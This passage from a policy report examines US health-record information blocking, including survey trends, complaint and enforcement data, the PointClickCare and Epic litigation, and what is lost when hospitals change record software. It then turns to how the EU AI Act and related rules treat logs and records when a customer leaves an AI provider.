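ONC thought that all of these could have played a part. The explanation about the definition is the most troublesome. Learning the definition could raise or lower the figures, so neither a rise nor a fall is good evidence that conduct changed. ONC thought it might also explain why reports about vendors rose from 17% to 22% in the same year, as hospitals discovered that conduct they had tolerated might be illegal.

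Exchange organisations faced a similar shift. In 2019 they answered before the final rule existed. ONC's *2025 National HIO Survey* (2025) told them to answer according to their understanding of the rules, under which a practice that fits an exception isn't blocking. It also told them to consider everything since April 2021, so an organisation that last met a refusal in 2021 could still report it in 2025. That would make the recent decline look smaller than it was.

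Two other possible flaws matter less. ONC drops hospitals that answer "don't know" from each measure, which can distort the percentages. If 18 of 100 hospitals report blocking and 10 don't know, the published figure is 18 out of 90, or 20%, and it falls to 18% if those ten later answer "never". But in the rounds up to 2023, the figure for blocking by any group included 6,950 of the 6,957 hospitals that had answered the blocking questions, so dropped answers can't explain much of its decline. The number of eligible exchange organisations also shrank, from 106 to 87. But even if the 19 that disappeared had all been among the 74 reporting blocking in 2019, the 2019 figure without them would have been 55 of 62, or 89%, still far above the 71% reported in 2025.

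Reports of blocking probably fell. The decline appears in two surveys with different respondents, and for most of the specific practices. The case that the ban caused it is much weaker, because much else was happening in the same years. Vendors had to supply FHIR interfaces by the end of 2022 to keep the relevant certification. Medicare continued to pay hospitals less if they did not make meaningful use of certified software. TEFCA began operating. According to Healthcare Dive, the government had not penalised anyone for blocking as of March 2026. The prospect of fines can deter people even if none have been imposed, but the FHIR requirement is at least as good an explanation for the growth in app access, since it obliged vendors to build the interfaces counted in those figures.

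### What better evidence would look like

Researchers could better judge whether the ban works by comparing vendors, which it covers, with health insurers, which it doesn't. In the 2023 survey, 9% of exchange organisations said they often or routinely saw insurers block information, and the 2025 questionnaire covered insurers again. If reports of blocking by vendors fell over several rounds while those about insurers stayed level, the case for the ban would be stronger. The comparison would be rough, because insurers hold different data and have different reasons to withhold it.

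The ban protected only the core list of data elements until October 2022, which allows a cleaner test of its effect. A researcher with records of actual requests could check whether vendors began releasing the remaining data faster after that date, using the core data as the comparison. This would measure conduct rather than opinion, and the comparison should account for general improvements in technology, since they should affect both kinds of data.

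Few organisations that experience information blocking complain about it. This limits how well complaints measure blocking, although a complaint, unlike a perception, concerns a particular event that somebody can investigate. In 2022, 1% of hospitals said they had reported blocking through ONC's online portal, while 26% said they had experienced it and rarely or never reported it. Exchange organisations were more willing to report it. Among those that said in the 2025 survey that they had experienced blocking, 22% had reported vendors' practices to the portal and 10% had reported hospitals'.

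## What complaints, investigations and court cases show

By the end of August 2025, more than four years after the ban took effect, ONC had logged 1,336 possible claims of information blocking, and the government had penalised nobody. Some companies have gone to court instead, and one won an injunction that a federal appeals court upheld in 2025.

### Who complains, and about whom

Anyone can report suspected information blocking through ONC's online portal. *IB Claims and ONC Direct Review* (Healy and Weaver, 2025) sorts the claims by who filed them and whom they accused. ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026) gives the same breakdown for the following spring. A claim can count in more than one row.

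| Possible claims | To 31 August 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,336 | 1,792 |
| Filed by patients | 785 | 1,096 |
| Filed by relatives or others for a patient | 198 | 242 |
| Filed by care providers | 184 | 216 |
| Filed by health software developers | 68 | 123 |
| Filed by exchange organisations | 6 | 7 |
| Against care providers | 1,062 | 1,407 |
| Against certified developers | 215 | 293 |
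| Against exchange organisations | 15 | 19 |

About four in five claims are against care providers, and only about one in six are against certified developers. Yet in the surveys, exchange organisations reported more blocking by vendors than by hospitals. The main reason for the difference is probably that patients file most of the claims. A patient who can't get a scan released deals with the hospital's records office, and can't tell whether the hospital is refusing or its software can't produce the file.

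Hospitals and exchange organisations deal with vendors, but in surveys that Healy and Weaver cite, 97% of the hospitals and 92% of the exchange organisations said they never or rarely report possible blocking to the health department. They may fear retaliation, since a hospital needs its vendor for support and repairs and may have years left on its contract. The law exempts from public-records requests anything that could identify a complainant, but a vendor could still work out who complained if it sent the disputed quote to only one hospital. The portal almost certainly understates blocking by vendors, though nobody knows by how much.

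Judging by the percentages in the 2025 survey, about a dozen exchange organisations said they had reported a vendor to the portal, but by the following spring ONC's analysts had attributed only seven claims to exchange organisations. The analysts infer who filed a claim from its text, so some of the missing claims may be among the 129 of unknown origin.

Complaints about AI records would probably be lopsided in the same way. A claimant who can't find out why the benefits office delayed a payment would complain about the office, even if the office's former AI provider was withholding the logs.

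The number of claims is growing fast. Reynolds (2026), in *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it*, put the total at 2,450 in October 2026. Claims averaged about 25 a month up to August 2025, roughly 65 a month from then until spring, and about 100 a month since. The crackdown that the health department announced in September 2025 is a likelier cause than a fourfold rise in blocking, because hospitals and exchange organisations reported less blocking in 2025 than before. Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon* points out that the announcement drew attention to the portal. People are also more willing to complain when they think somebody might act on it. Software developers, some of which presumably need data from larger vendors' systems, filed 68 claims in the portal's first 53 months and 55 in the next seven or so.

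A claim is only an allegation, and ONC warns that logging one doesn't mean anybody has investigated it. In 50 of the 1,792 claims, the accused didn't appear to belong to any of the groups the ban covers. The counts can help investigators decide where to look, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of violations.

### Five years without a penalty

The inspector general had no power to fine anyone until HHS OIG's *Grants, Contracts, and Other Agreements* (2023) set up the fines, more than two years after the information blocking ban took effect. The disincentives for care providers took another year. Arnold & Porter's *HHS-OIG and ASTP Jointly Issue Information Blocking Enforcement Alert* (2025) describes the time before the 2025 crackdown as "an extended period of inaction".

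| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 April 2021 | The ban takes effect |
| 1 September 2023 | The inspector general can start fining vendors and exchange organisations |
| July 2024 | Medicare disincentives for care providers take effect |
| 3 September 2025 | The health department announces a crackdown |
| 11 February 2026 | ONC announces that it is sending notices to developers |

The fines are not retroactive, according to Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026). The inspector general can't, for example, fine a vendor for charging a departing hospital an illegal export fee in 2022.

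The inspector general's *Information Blocking* page also lists several steps before a complaint can lead to a fine. The office first checks the complaint against its priorities, which include harm to patients, long duration, financial loss and actual knowledge. These are broad enough to cover much of what a departing hospital might complain about. If the office opens a case, it gathers documents, interviews people and gives the accused organisation a chance to respond. Only then can it send a demand letter, which the organisation can appeal.

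ONC can also act against developers, because they must refrain from information blocking to keep their certification. It can start a review itself if it reasonably believes that a developer has broken this condition. Thomas Keane, who heads ONC, announced in February 2026 that the office was sending notices.

Lawyers describe these notices differently. Pitman and Franco (2026), in *The Wait Is Over*, and Spencer Fane call them notices of *potential* nonconformity, while Alston & Bird call them letters of nonconformity. Under its rules, ONC issues a notice of nonconformity after determining that a developer has failed to conform, whereas a notice of potential nonconformity would mean that ONC was still investigating. Alston & Bird say the notices also concerned the performance of interfaces, so some may be about poor software rather than deliberate obstruction.

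A developer that breaks the rules can still keep its certification. Keane told a conference that developers could first respond to the notice, and that ONC would then work on a corrective plan with any that were breaking the rules. Healthcare Dive reported that ONC would withdraw certification only if the developer neglected the plan. This may get records shared sooner than a long legal fight would. But a developer could block information for years, stop when ONC steps in and stay certified, though the inspector general could still fine it.

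Apparently the government has still not penalised anyone for information blocking. Keane said in February 2026 that there had been no enforcement actions, and that is the latest explicit official statement. The inspector general's page, last updated on 27 May, lists no case, and Reynolds, who warned doctors about penalties in October, names none either. A case could be under way without being public, because ONC publishes names only once a settlement or penalty is final.

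The lack of penalties is not evidence that vendors comply, because with so little enforcement, the list of offenders would be empty even if every vendor broke the rules.

### How a competitor got its access back

The ban gives private parties no right to sue over information blocking, so Real Time Medical Systems, a Maryland company, sued PointClickCare under state law instead. Real Time analyses nursing-home records for early signs of illness, such as changes in weight, and alerts the staff. About 1,400 of the 1,700 facilities it served kept their records in software from PointClickCare, which serves more than half of US nursing homes.

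According to the appeals court's opinion, *Real Time Medical Systems, Inc. v. PointClickCare Technologies, Inc* (Wynn, 2025), Real Time had used bots, programs that log in like human users, to download the records since 2014. Doing it by hand would have taken 450 people working around the clock. PointClickCare raised no concerns for about eight years, during which it began planning a competing product. In November 2022, it started testing suspected bots with CAPTCHAs, distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Real Time assembled a team of people to solve them.

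In October 2023, PointClickCare switched to images that people couldn't read either, and it blocked accounts that failed to read them. By early November, Real Time had lost all access at more than 700 facilities. The companies discussed other ways of supplying the data, but each existing option would have provided at most about 30% of it. PointClickCare's standard contract for one option would also have barred Real Time from developing any product that PointClickCare considered directly competitive. Engineers from both companies then began building a connection that would have met Real Time's needs. They had done about a third of the work when PointClickCare broke off the talks.

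Real Time sued for unfair competition in January 2024, arguing that the lockouts were unfair because they were illegal information blocking. A federal district court granted a preliminary injunction that July, and the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld it in March 2025. Wynn concluded that a company can use a violation of the ban as evidence for a claim under Maryland law, and that Congress had not ruled out such claims. A federal court in California had taken a similar view of that state's law in 2024.

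PointClickCare conceded that the unreadable puzzles and lockouts would be information blocking unless an exception applied. It relied on the exceptions for manner, performance and security. The court held that the company doing the blocking must prove that an exception applies, and that PointClickCare had not done so. One of its executives testified that it documented every outage, but the only concrete data it produced about the effect of Real Time's bots were two graphs from April 2023. Its policy on bots set no objective limit on use, and it let its own competing product collect data automatically. (Its lawyers argued that this was safe because the systems were integrated.)

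The burden of proof made a large difference here. If Real Time had needed to disprove the exceptions, it would have had to show that its bots did not strain PointClickCare's servers, and PointClickCare held the relevant records. An AI customer would be in a similar position if its provider refused, on security grounds, to export logs.

Wynn also read the manner exception narrowly. The vendor must still deliver all the protected information that the other side requested, whatever method it uses. A vendor can't meet the exception by offering only the third of the data that is available through its standard interface.

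The ruling is still preliminary, because the courts have decided only that Real Time was likely to win on the evidence so far. The Fourth Circuit refused a rehearing by the full court on 23 April 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *PointClickCare Denied En Banc Hearing to Overturn Preliminary Injunction*. The case tracker on The Sequoia Project's *Real Time Medical Systems, Inc., v. PointClickCare Technologies Inc., d/b/a PointClickCare* lists no later step. Real Time was a competitor with a business to protect, which suits a claim of unfair competition. A hospital leaving its vendor might have to rely on its contract instead, and a patient would probably find it even harder to bring a case.

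The American Hospital Association and the EHR Association filed a joint brief in support of PointClickCare. The hospital association objected that suits like this one let competitors bypass the health department and enforce the ban themselves. Hospitals had reason to side with a vendor because the ban covers them too, and they could be the next defendants. The brief argued that organisations need a common understanding of what the law forbids, and that exclusive federal enforcement would provide it best. Wynn accepted that the worry about predictability was genuine. Courts applying different states' laws could reach different answers. But the argument is weaker because federal enforcement had produced no answers by then, while Real Time had its injunction within ten months of the first unreadable image.

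### The antitrust cases against Epic

Two other plaintiffs have accused Epic of using its control over records to keep out competitors. Particle Health, a startup, sued in federal court in New York. According to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025), Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled on 5 September 2025 that Particle could pursue its claims of monopolisation, attempted monopolisation and monopoly leveraging. Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward* reported that a claim of interference with contracts also survived. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*, Epic pointed out that the judge had dismissed most of the claims, and Particle's chief executive pointed out that all three core monopolisation claims had survived.

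The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so Particle still had to prove its allegations.

Texas sued Epic in state court on 10 December 2025. The state alleges that Epic is the dominant vendor and uses an "anticompetitive playbook" that keeps hospitals and patients from getting key data, according to *Texas Files Antitrust Suit Against Epic Systems Over Health Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market* (Landi, 2025) reports that the state also accuses Epic of restricting parents' access to their children's records. That accusation may be harder to judge, because some restrictions on parents protect teenagers' confidential care.

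Neither case appears to have produced a decision on the facts, and even a final judgment might not settle whether Epic blocked information. A monopolisation claim depends on market power and harm to competition. The information-blocking ban requires neither, so even a vendor with 1% of the market can violate it. Epic could therefore win because a court defined the market broadly, and still have withheld records illegally.

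### When the requester is the one at fault

According to headlines in Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*, Epic has also sued a health information network over alleged misuse of medical records, and in an Epic court case, a company called GuardDog Telehealth admitted to improper record sharing. The admission is good evidence that misuse happens, but it doesn't show how common misuse is or whether Epic's allegations against the network are true.

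A duty to share records could invite fraudulent requests. Suppose a company registers as a clinic and requests thousands of records "for treatment", planning to sell them to law firms looking for clients. A hospital's software answers such requests automatically, and nobody at the hospital knows whether the company has ever treated these patients. The hospital risks a complaint of information blocking if it refuses, but it can't get the records back once it complies. Delaying the response could also harm patients, since a real clinic may be waiting for a list of a patient's allergies.

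Checks on requesters are therefore necessary, but a vendor can also use them against competitors, and both may be true in the same dispute. In its statement on the Particle ruling, Epic quoted the judge as finding that a corrective plan that Carequality, a record-exchange body, imposed on Particle was "entirely reasonable". The same judge let the monopolisation claims against Epic continue.

The PointClickCare case illustrates how the conditions of the security exception help to tell a real safeguard from a pretext. Checks by someone other than the vendor may also help. *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026) reports that ONC awarded a contract in June 2026 to oversee TEFCA's data-sharing rules.

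An AI provider would have to check requests too, because logs like the benefits office's are full of claimants' personal details. Checking should be fairly easy when the office itself asks, since the provider already knows its customer. A request from an outside auditor, or from a new provider that claims to act for the office, would need proof of authority. A rule for AI could set in advance what proof is enough, so that the provider holding the logs can't keep asking for more.

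## What survives when a hospital changes its record software

A hospital that gets its records out of the old vendor's system still has to get them into the new one, and hospitals lose information at this stage even when nobody obstructs the move. Researchers have studied what happens to patients' records, though not very thoroughly, and have paid much less attention to records of how people used the old software and how well it worked.

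### Moving the patients' records

Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues (2023), in *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, looked for every peer-reviewed study of a switch between record systems and found 40, published up to July 2022. Only eight dealt with moving the data. Staff at some sites retyped old records by hand, while staff at others wrote scripts to automate the typing or matched free-text notes to a standard vocabulary. Hospitals probably wouldn't automate typing if their new systems could import the old files directly. One of the eight studies, which combined two case studies with a review of earlier work, found that no two sites had moved their data in the same way.

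The 40 studies may well make switching systems look easier than it is. Many come from single institutions with strong research departments, and the most common switch was from a homegrown system to Epic. A hospital that built its own system has no old vendor to argue with and probably employs people who know what each field means. Hospitals also don't publish everything that goes wrong. The US Defense Department has been replacing its record system since 2013, and Miake-Lye and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study of the replacement.

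Some hospitals deliberately transfer only some of their data. The academic pathology department in *Data migration, validation and implementation of a new laboratory information system* moved ten years of results into Epic because it couldn't afford to move more, and put older results in a separate archive linked to Epic. A doctor can presumably still look up an old biopsy there, but a program that searches only the main record won't find it.

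The hospital's first checks of that transfer focused on high-volume tests, such as routine electrolyte blood panels, and left out pathology results. The department then ran two more checks, one for Epic and one for the archive. The transfer had also missed results for people who had no patient number at the hospital because its pathologists had reviewed their samples before their first visit.

Choosing the test cases at random might not have helped. Suppose one result in 500 is a pathology report. A random sample of 200 results will contain no pathology reports about two times in three, so the hospital could find no errors without having checked a single one. To test rare kinds of record, it has to select them deliberately.

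Other information arrives in a form that the new software can't use. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* reports that recall intervals, the time after which a patient should return for another colonoscopy, rarely survive a move intact, and that hospitals then fall back on a generic interval. Suppose a doctor found polyps and told the patient to come back in three years, but the new system shows a default of ten. The doctor's note is still in the chart, but the reminder will go out seven years late. As with the glucose result, nothing looks wrong on the screen. Reading a chart to recover such details can take up to 30 minutes, so a hospital with 10,000 of these patients could need up to 5,000 hours.

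### What the move costs

Researchers have published little about what these moves cost. The nearest thing to financial evidence in the 40 studies is a finding that switching did not seem to affect hospitals' bond ratings. That suggests rating agencies didn't see the expense as a threat to the hospitals' finances, but it doesn't show what the hospitals paid.

*Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic* (Moloney and Sundareswaran, 2026) gives a better idea of the work involved. It followed an Ontario practice with 11 doctors and about 13,000 patients. The doctors first discussed leaving their vendor in February 2022 because its costs were rising unpredictably, it was unresponsive, and their server was losing support. They watched demonstrations from five other vendors and committed to a new one that October. The study ended in November 2024, about a month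 after the new system went live.

The move took more than two and a half years, even though the practice was much smaller than any hospital. Staff said much of the preparation was unpaid. One of the researchers was a doctor who went through the move, which makes the account less independent, though it also draws on 545 emails, minutes and other documents. A free export would have saved this practice some money, but the practice would still have had to choose the new product, train its staff and check the charts.

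### What went wrong afterwards

Several of the studies that Miake-Lye and colleagues reviewed tracked what happened once the new system was running.

| Where | What got worse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A large academic health system | Medication safety reports for children rose fivefold | Three months |
| A glaucoma practice | Productivity fell | Six months |
| Intermountain, a hospital and clinic network | Emergency patients waited and stayed longer | Within a year |
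| Four Intermountain regions | Fewer diabetic patients had their blood pressure under control | 7 to 16 months in two regions |
| Intermountain | New patient visits and laboratory orders fell | Not by the end of the study |
| Six Mayo Clinic sites | Patients were less satisfied | 9 to 15 months |

Changing record systems doesn't seem to have caused the serious harm to patients that people feared most. A study of 17 hospitals, based on Medicare data, found no link between changing systems and deaths within 30 days, readmissions or a standard set of safety problems. At Weill Cornell, doctors made fewer prescribing errors over the two years after the switch.

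It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from lost data, because staff were also learning new software. The Intermountain study has the best design. It tracked 41 measures monthly for six and a half years and compared sites that had switched with sites in the same network that hadn't. This helps show that the switch caused a change, but not which part of the switch was responsible.

After another health system changed its software, its staff got six times as many warnings about drug interactions. Its managers then cut the warnings by 51%, which would still leave nearly three times as many as before the change. This could have happened even if every patient's medication list had transferred perfectly, because the rules for when to show a warning are part of the software. A hospital may have spent years adjusting those rules in its old system. If it can't transfer them, it has to start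 again with the new vendor's settings, much as the benefits office would have to start again without its fine-tuned model.

### The untested full export

US law now entitles a hospital that is changing vendors to an export of every patient's full record, in whatever format the old vendor has chosen and described. Nobody seems to have published a study that counts what is missing after such an export is loaded into another vendor's system. The 40 studies can't show this, because the literature search that found them ended three months before the ban on information blocking covered full records.

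Medical imaging offers some indirect evidence. Radiology has a common format, DICOM, and *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, a white paper from two professional societies, treats its benefits for moving images between systems as well established. Images in obsolete or proprietary formats are harder to move, and the converted images are less useful if their descriptive data is incomplete. This suggests that letting each vendor choose its format makes data harder to move later. A published description of the format should help, because the new vendor can work out what each field means, but it can't restore a field that the old vendor left out.

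A hospital could test this by exporting and importing the charts of a few hundred patients, including some with rare kinds of record, and having clinicians compare the two versions. The test would cost little compared with the move itself. The American Hospital Association's survey question about bulk export can't show whether the exported files were complete.

### What audit logs record

Hospital software also keeps an audit log, a list of who did what in the system and when. It might show that a nurse opened a chart at 8:55 and that a doctor signed an order at 9:05. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* traces the requirement to keep these logs to HIPAA's Security Rule and the need to protect privacy. A hospital can use the log to find out which employee looked up a neighbour's test results.

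Researchers have since used the logs for other purposes, such as measuring how long doctors spend on their charts without observing them directly. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, found 102 articles based on such logs from July 2019 to December 2021, about three times as many as in the previous two and a half years.

An audit log mainly records what people do, so it only partly resembles an AI system's log. It may show that a doctor dismissed a sepsis warning but not which data and model version produced the warning. A hospital would need to know both to work out whether the doctor or the model was wrong.

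The ban on information blocking probably doesn't cover audit logs. A list of the people who opened a chart is neither a medical nor a billing record, and hospitals normally use it to check on their staff, not to make decisions about patients. If a hospital did use a log to make a decision about a patient, the ban might cover that log. In most cases, though, a vendor could probably refuse to hand over the log, or charge heavily for it, without violating the ban.

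### One doctor, two logs

A hospital that gets its old log may still be unable to compare it with the new one. Suppose a doctor opens a chart at 9:00:00 and clicks on the laboratory results at 9:00:30. The doctor reads them for three minutes without touching the keyboard or mouse, opens the medication list at 9:03:30 and closes the chart at 9:04:00.

Cerner, now part of Oracle, counts time as active use if the logged events are less than 45 seconds apart. The first and last 30 seconds meet this test but the three minutes of reading don't, so Cerner counts one minute of active use. (Cerner also counts a minute as active if the user makes more than 15 keystrokes or 3 mouse clicks, or moves the mouse more than 1,700 pixels. This example assumes the doctor does none of these.) A second, hypothetical vendor counts all the time a chart is open, so it counts four minutes.

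If the hospital moves from Cerner to the second vendor, the time its doctors spend on charts like this one will immediately appear to quadruple. A manager might wrongly blame the new software for slowing everybody down, and a safety committee that worries about doctors rushing through results might wrongly conclude that they have become more careful.

Specialists can get these definitions wrong too. In their *Correction to* that article (2022), Rule and colleagues explained that they had described only part of Cerner's definition and had left out the 45-second test. Someone in a hospital's quality department is unlikely to do better years after the old vendor's support staff have stopped answering questions.

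Keeping the individual events as well as the totals helps. Of the 102 articles, 40 used measures that the vendor had calculated and 61 used measures that the researchers had calculated themselves. A hospital can recalculate its old figures using the new vendor's definition if it has the raw events and both systems logged the same kinds of event, but it can't do so from the old vendor's monthly totals alone.

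*Emerging Domains for Measuring Health Care Delivery With Electronic Health Record Metadata* gives a fairly optimistic view of comparing logs across institutions. Logs differ between vendors, and hospitals add their own settings and outside modules, but the logs share enough structure for careful researchers to make measures comparable. Doing this well takes clinicians who can interpret the entries and, ideally, an observer who times people at work to check the results. A research team can arrange that more easily than a hospital that is changing its software.

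### A label for predictive tools

Audit logs record what people did with the software. A separate federal rule dealt with how well its predictions worked. Since January 2025, vendors of certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning or a readmission score, have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC calls "source attributes" or a "model card".

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of these attributes, including who developed and paid for the tool, when the developer last revised it, what it is for and what it should not be used for. Others describe the training and test data, and whether the tool uses demographic or social information about patients. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, the attributes also cover the tool's known risks, how well it performs, and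 how the developer validated it and will monitor it. Vendors also had to apply risk management to these tools.

The duty had gaps even while it was in force. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that it applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, so a hospital that bought a separate product or built its own model got no label under the rule. The label also described the developer's tests, which may have involved patients very different from the hospital's own.

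Users see the attributes on screen or through a link in the software. Because the attributes aren't patient data, they are unlikely to be part of the export when a hospital changes vendor. Unless the hospital saved a copy, it could lose them along with the software.

### Why ONC removed the label

In December 2025, less than a year after vendors had to start supplying the source attributes, ONC proposed to abolish them. It did so in the HTI-5 final rule of October 2026. The duty to supply them ends on 28 December 2026, the rule's effective date according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

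ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients. When it made the proposal, it also said the labels had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Nobody appears to have published a study of how often people used the labels or what they did differently after reading one, and there was hardly time to do such a study before the proposal came out.

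Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the labels at the bedside, but argues that clinicians were never the main readers and that the labels were more useful to the people who buy software for a hospital and the committees that oversee its safety. A large majority of the public comments on the proposal opposed the removal, and some made this point. The number of comments doesn't prove much, since people who dislike a proposal are more likely to write in, but the argument is a good one. Counting how often people open labels can understate their usefulness. A committee might open a label once, see that the developer never tested the tool on children, and keep the tool out of the children's ward.

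ONC also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination. *Nonalgorithmic* counters that many of the tools built into record software fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left, and it doesn't address a tool that performs equally badly for everyone.

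The third reason was the burden on vendors, which ONC thought discouraged investment. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports projected savings of $108.1 million a year. That figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the labels cost.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital system may well get it, but a small rural hospital, which got the label without asking under the old rule, has less bargaining power.

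Nonalgorithmic also points to WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the figure to 84%, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The essay uses this result to defend the labels, but it is a better argument for logs, because a developer's description of its tool, written in advance, could not have included it. Calculating it required both the AI's answer and the reviewer's answer for each request.

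### The audit requirements stayed

ONC had planned to cut much more. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that it would have removed all 13 privacy and security criteria, including three on audit logs. Those three cover recording events in a way that resists tampering, producing audit reports, and auditing what users do with health information. ONC argued in the proposal that certification was probably no longer a main reason for vendors to protect privacy and security, and it didn't expect them to drop functions they already had.

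The final rule appears to have kept these criteria. Pennic reports that it preserved the foundational privacy and security requirements, and Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, writes that it kept all of them, which would include the three on audit logs. Certified software therefore still has to keep a log of its use, but its vendor no longer has to explain how its predictive tools were tested. The audit criteria cover keeping a log and reporting from it, but they don't require a vendor to give the log to a departing hospital in a form that the next vendor's software can read.

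### Which records moved better

Patients' records moved to the new software, with gaps that hospitals sometimes found and repaired. Researchers have barely studied what happened to the records needed to check the software itself. As Miake-Lye and colleagues describe them, the eight studies of data migration deal with patients' information such as allergies, immunisations and scans. None seems to follow an audit log, or the test results of a predictive tool, from one vendor to another.

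There are good reasons to expect these records to survive less often. The export duty probably doesn't cover them, and a hospital can treat its patients on the new software's first day without them, so they are easy to leave until later. If a family asks in 2028 why a sepsis warning never appeared in 2025, a hospital that has since changed vendor should still have the patient's chart but may have no way to find out what the old software did with it.

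## What existing laws require for AI records and for switching

The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep records of certain AI systems, and its Data Act already lets customers of cloud services take their data when they leave. Lawmakers wrote the two laws separately, and neither covers some of the records that a departing customer needs. The United States has no general law of either kind. It has purchasing guidance for federal agencies, and California and New York have laws on the most powerful models.

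To see what the EU laws would do, suppose the benefits office is in an EU country.

### Records under the AI Act

The AI Act's record duties cover systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III. One listed use is assessing who is eligible for public benefits, so the office's claim screening probably counts.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

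Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act would therefore not require any of these records for an old credit-scoring system that a bank kept using. If the bank then changed provider and wanted to compare the two systems, the Act would cover only the new one.

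*Logs.* *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the customer monitor the system. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For a system like the office's, it doesn't expressly require the log to show the model version, the instructions or the reason the model returned. A log could therefore arguably comply without letting the office reconstruct a decision.

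Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Customers must do the same for the logs under their control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. With a hosted model, the provider may control the detailed log while the office controls only what its own software saved. Neither has to give its logs to the other when the office leaves the provider.

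The six-month minimum is also short. If the model sends a claim for closer inspection in March 2028 and the claimant appeals in October, the minimum period will already have ended. The office could argue that the provider should have kept the log for longer, because the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and people appeal benefits decisions. But data-protection law may be a reason to delete it earlier.

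The provider must explain to customers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, as datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* notes. An office that follows these instructions from the first day will have its own copy of the logs and won't need to ask for one when it leaves the provider.

Technical documentation has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, so it should include the provider's own test results. The provider must keep it for ten years after putting the system on the market, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Documentation keeping*. However, the provider keeps it for national authorities, and this duty gives a departing customer no right to a copy. Because the ten years run from the start of sales, a provider that launches a system in 2028 and withdraws it in 2036 can discard the documentation two years later.

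In a paragraph that DATUREX, a data-protection consultancy, reproduces, the Act requires each member state to decide how the documentation will stay available to authorities if the provider goes bankrupt. There seems to be no matching rule for logs.

After a sale, the provider must monitor how its system performs in use, following a written plan. The Commission was going to prescribe a binding template for these plans. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Commission now only has to issue guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027. The customer must also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents. Both duties apply to one system at a time, so nobody has to connect the old system's monitoring data to the new one's. The weekly check on disabled claimants could therefore stop and restart on a different measure without breaking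 this rule.

Authorities are better placed than customers to obtain records because they can demand access to a provider's logs. For many systems whose maker also built the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office can order a company to keep all the data and documents the office needs to check compliance. Such an order could preserve records that a departing customer wants, but only if the AI Office happens to be looking into the same system.

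The Act also has no counterpart to FHIR yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Until a logging standard exists, two providers can comply with the Act even if their logs don't match.

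### When the office itself is the "provider"

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. If the company that runs the office's model sells a general model, and the office turned it into a tool for screening claims, the office rather than the company is probably the provider. The office would then have to produce the documentation and the monitoring plan, even though the company holds much of the information they require.

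The Act deals with this in two ways. A company whose ordinary AI system somebody else turns into a high-risk one has to cooperate with the new provider. The 2026 amendments spell out what this includes where relevant: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is the closest the AI Act comes to a duty to transfer records. But a company escapes it by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service might be enough. (What providers' contracts actually say is a matter for the next section.)

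The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The European Union added fines in 2026 for breaching either rule. A well-advised office could use the agreement to secure test results and version histories in advance. But neither rule sets a deadline or format for handing anything over when the customer leaves, because lawmakers designed them to get a system approved and keep it compliant.

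### Leaving a cloud service, step by step

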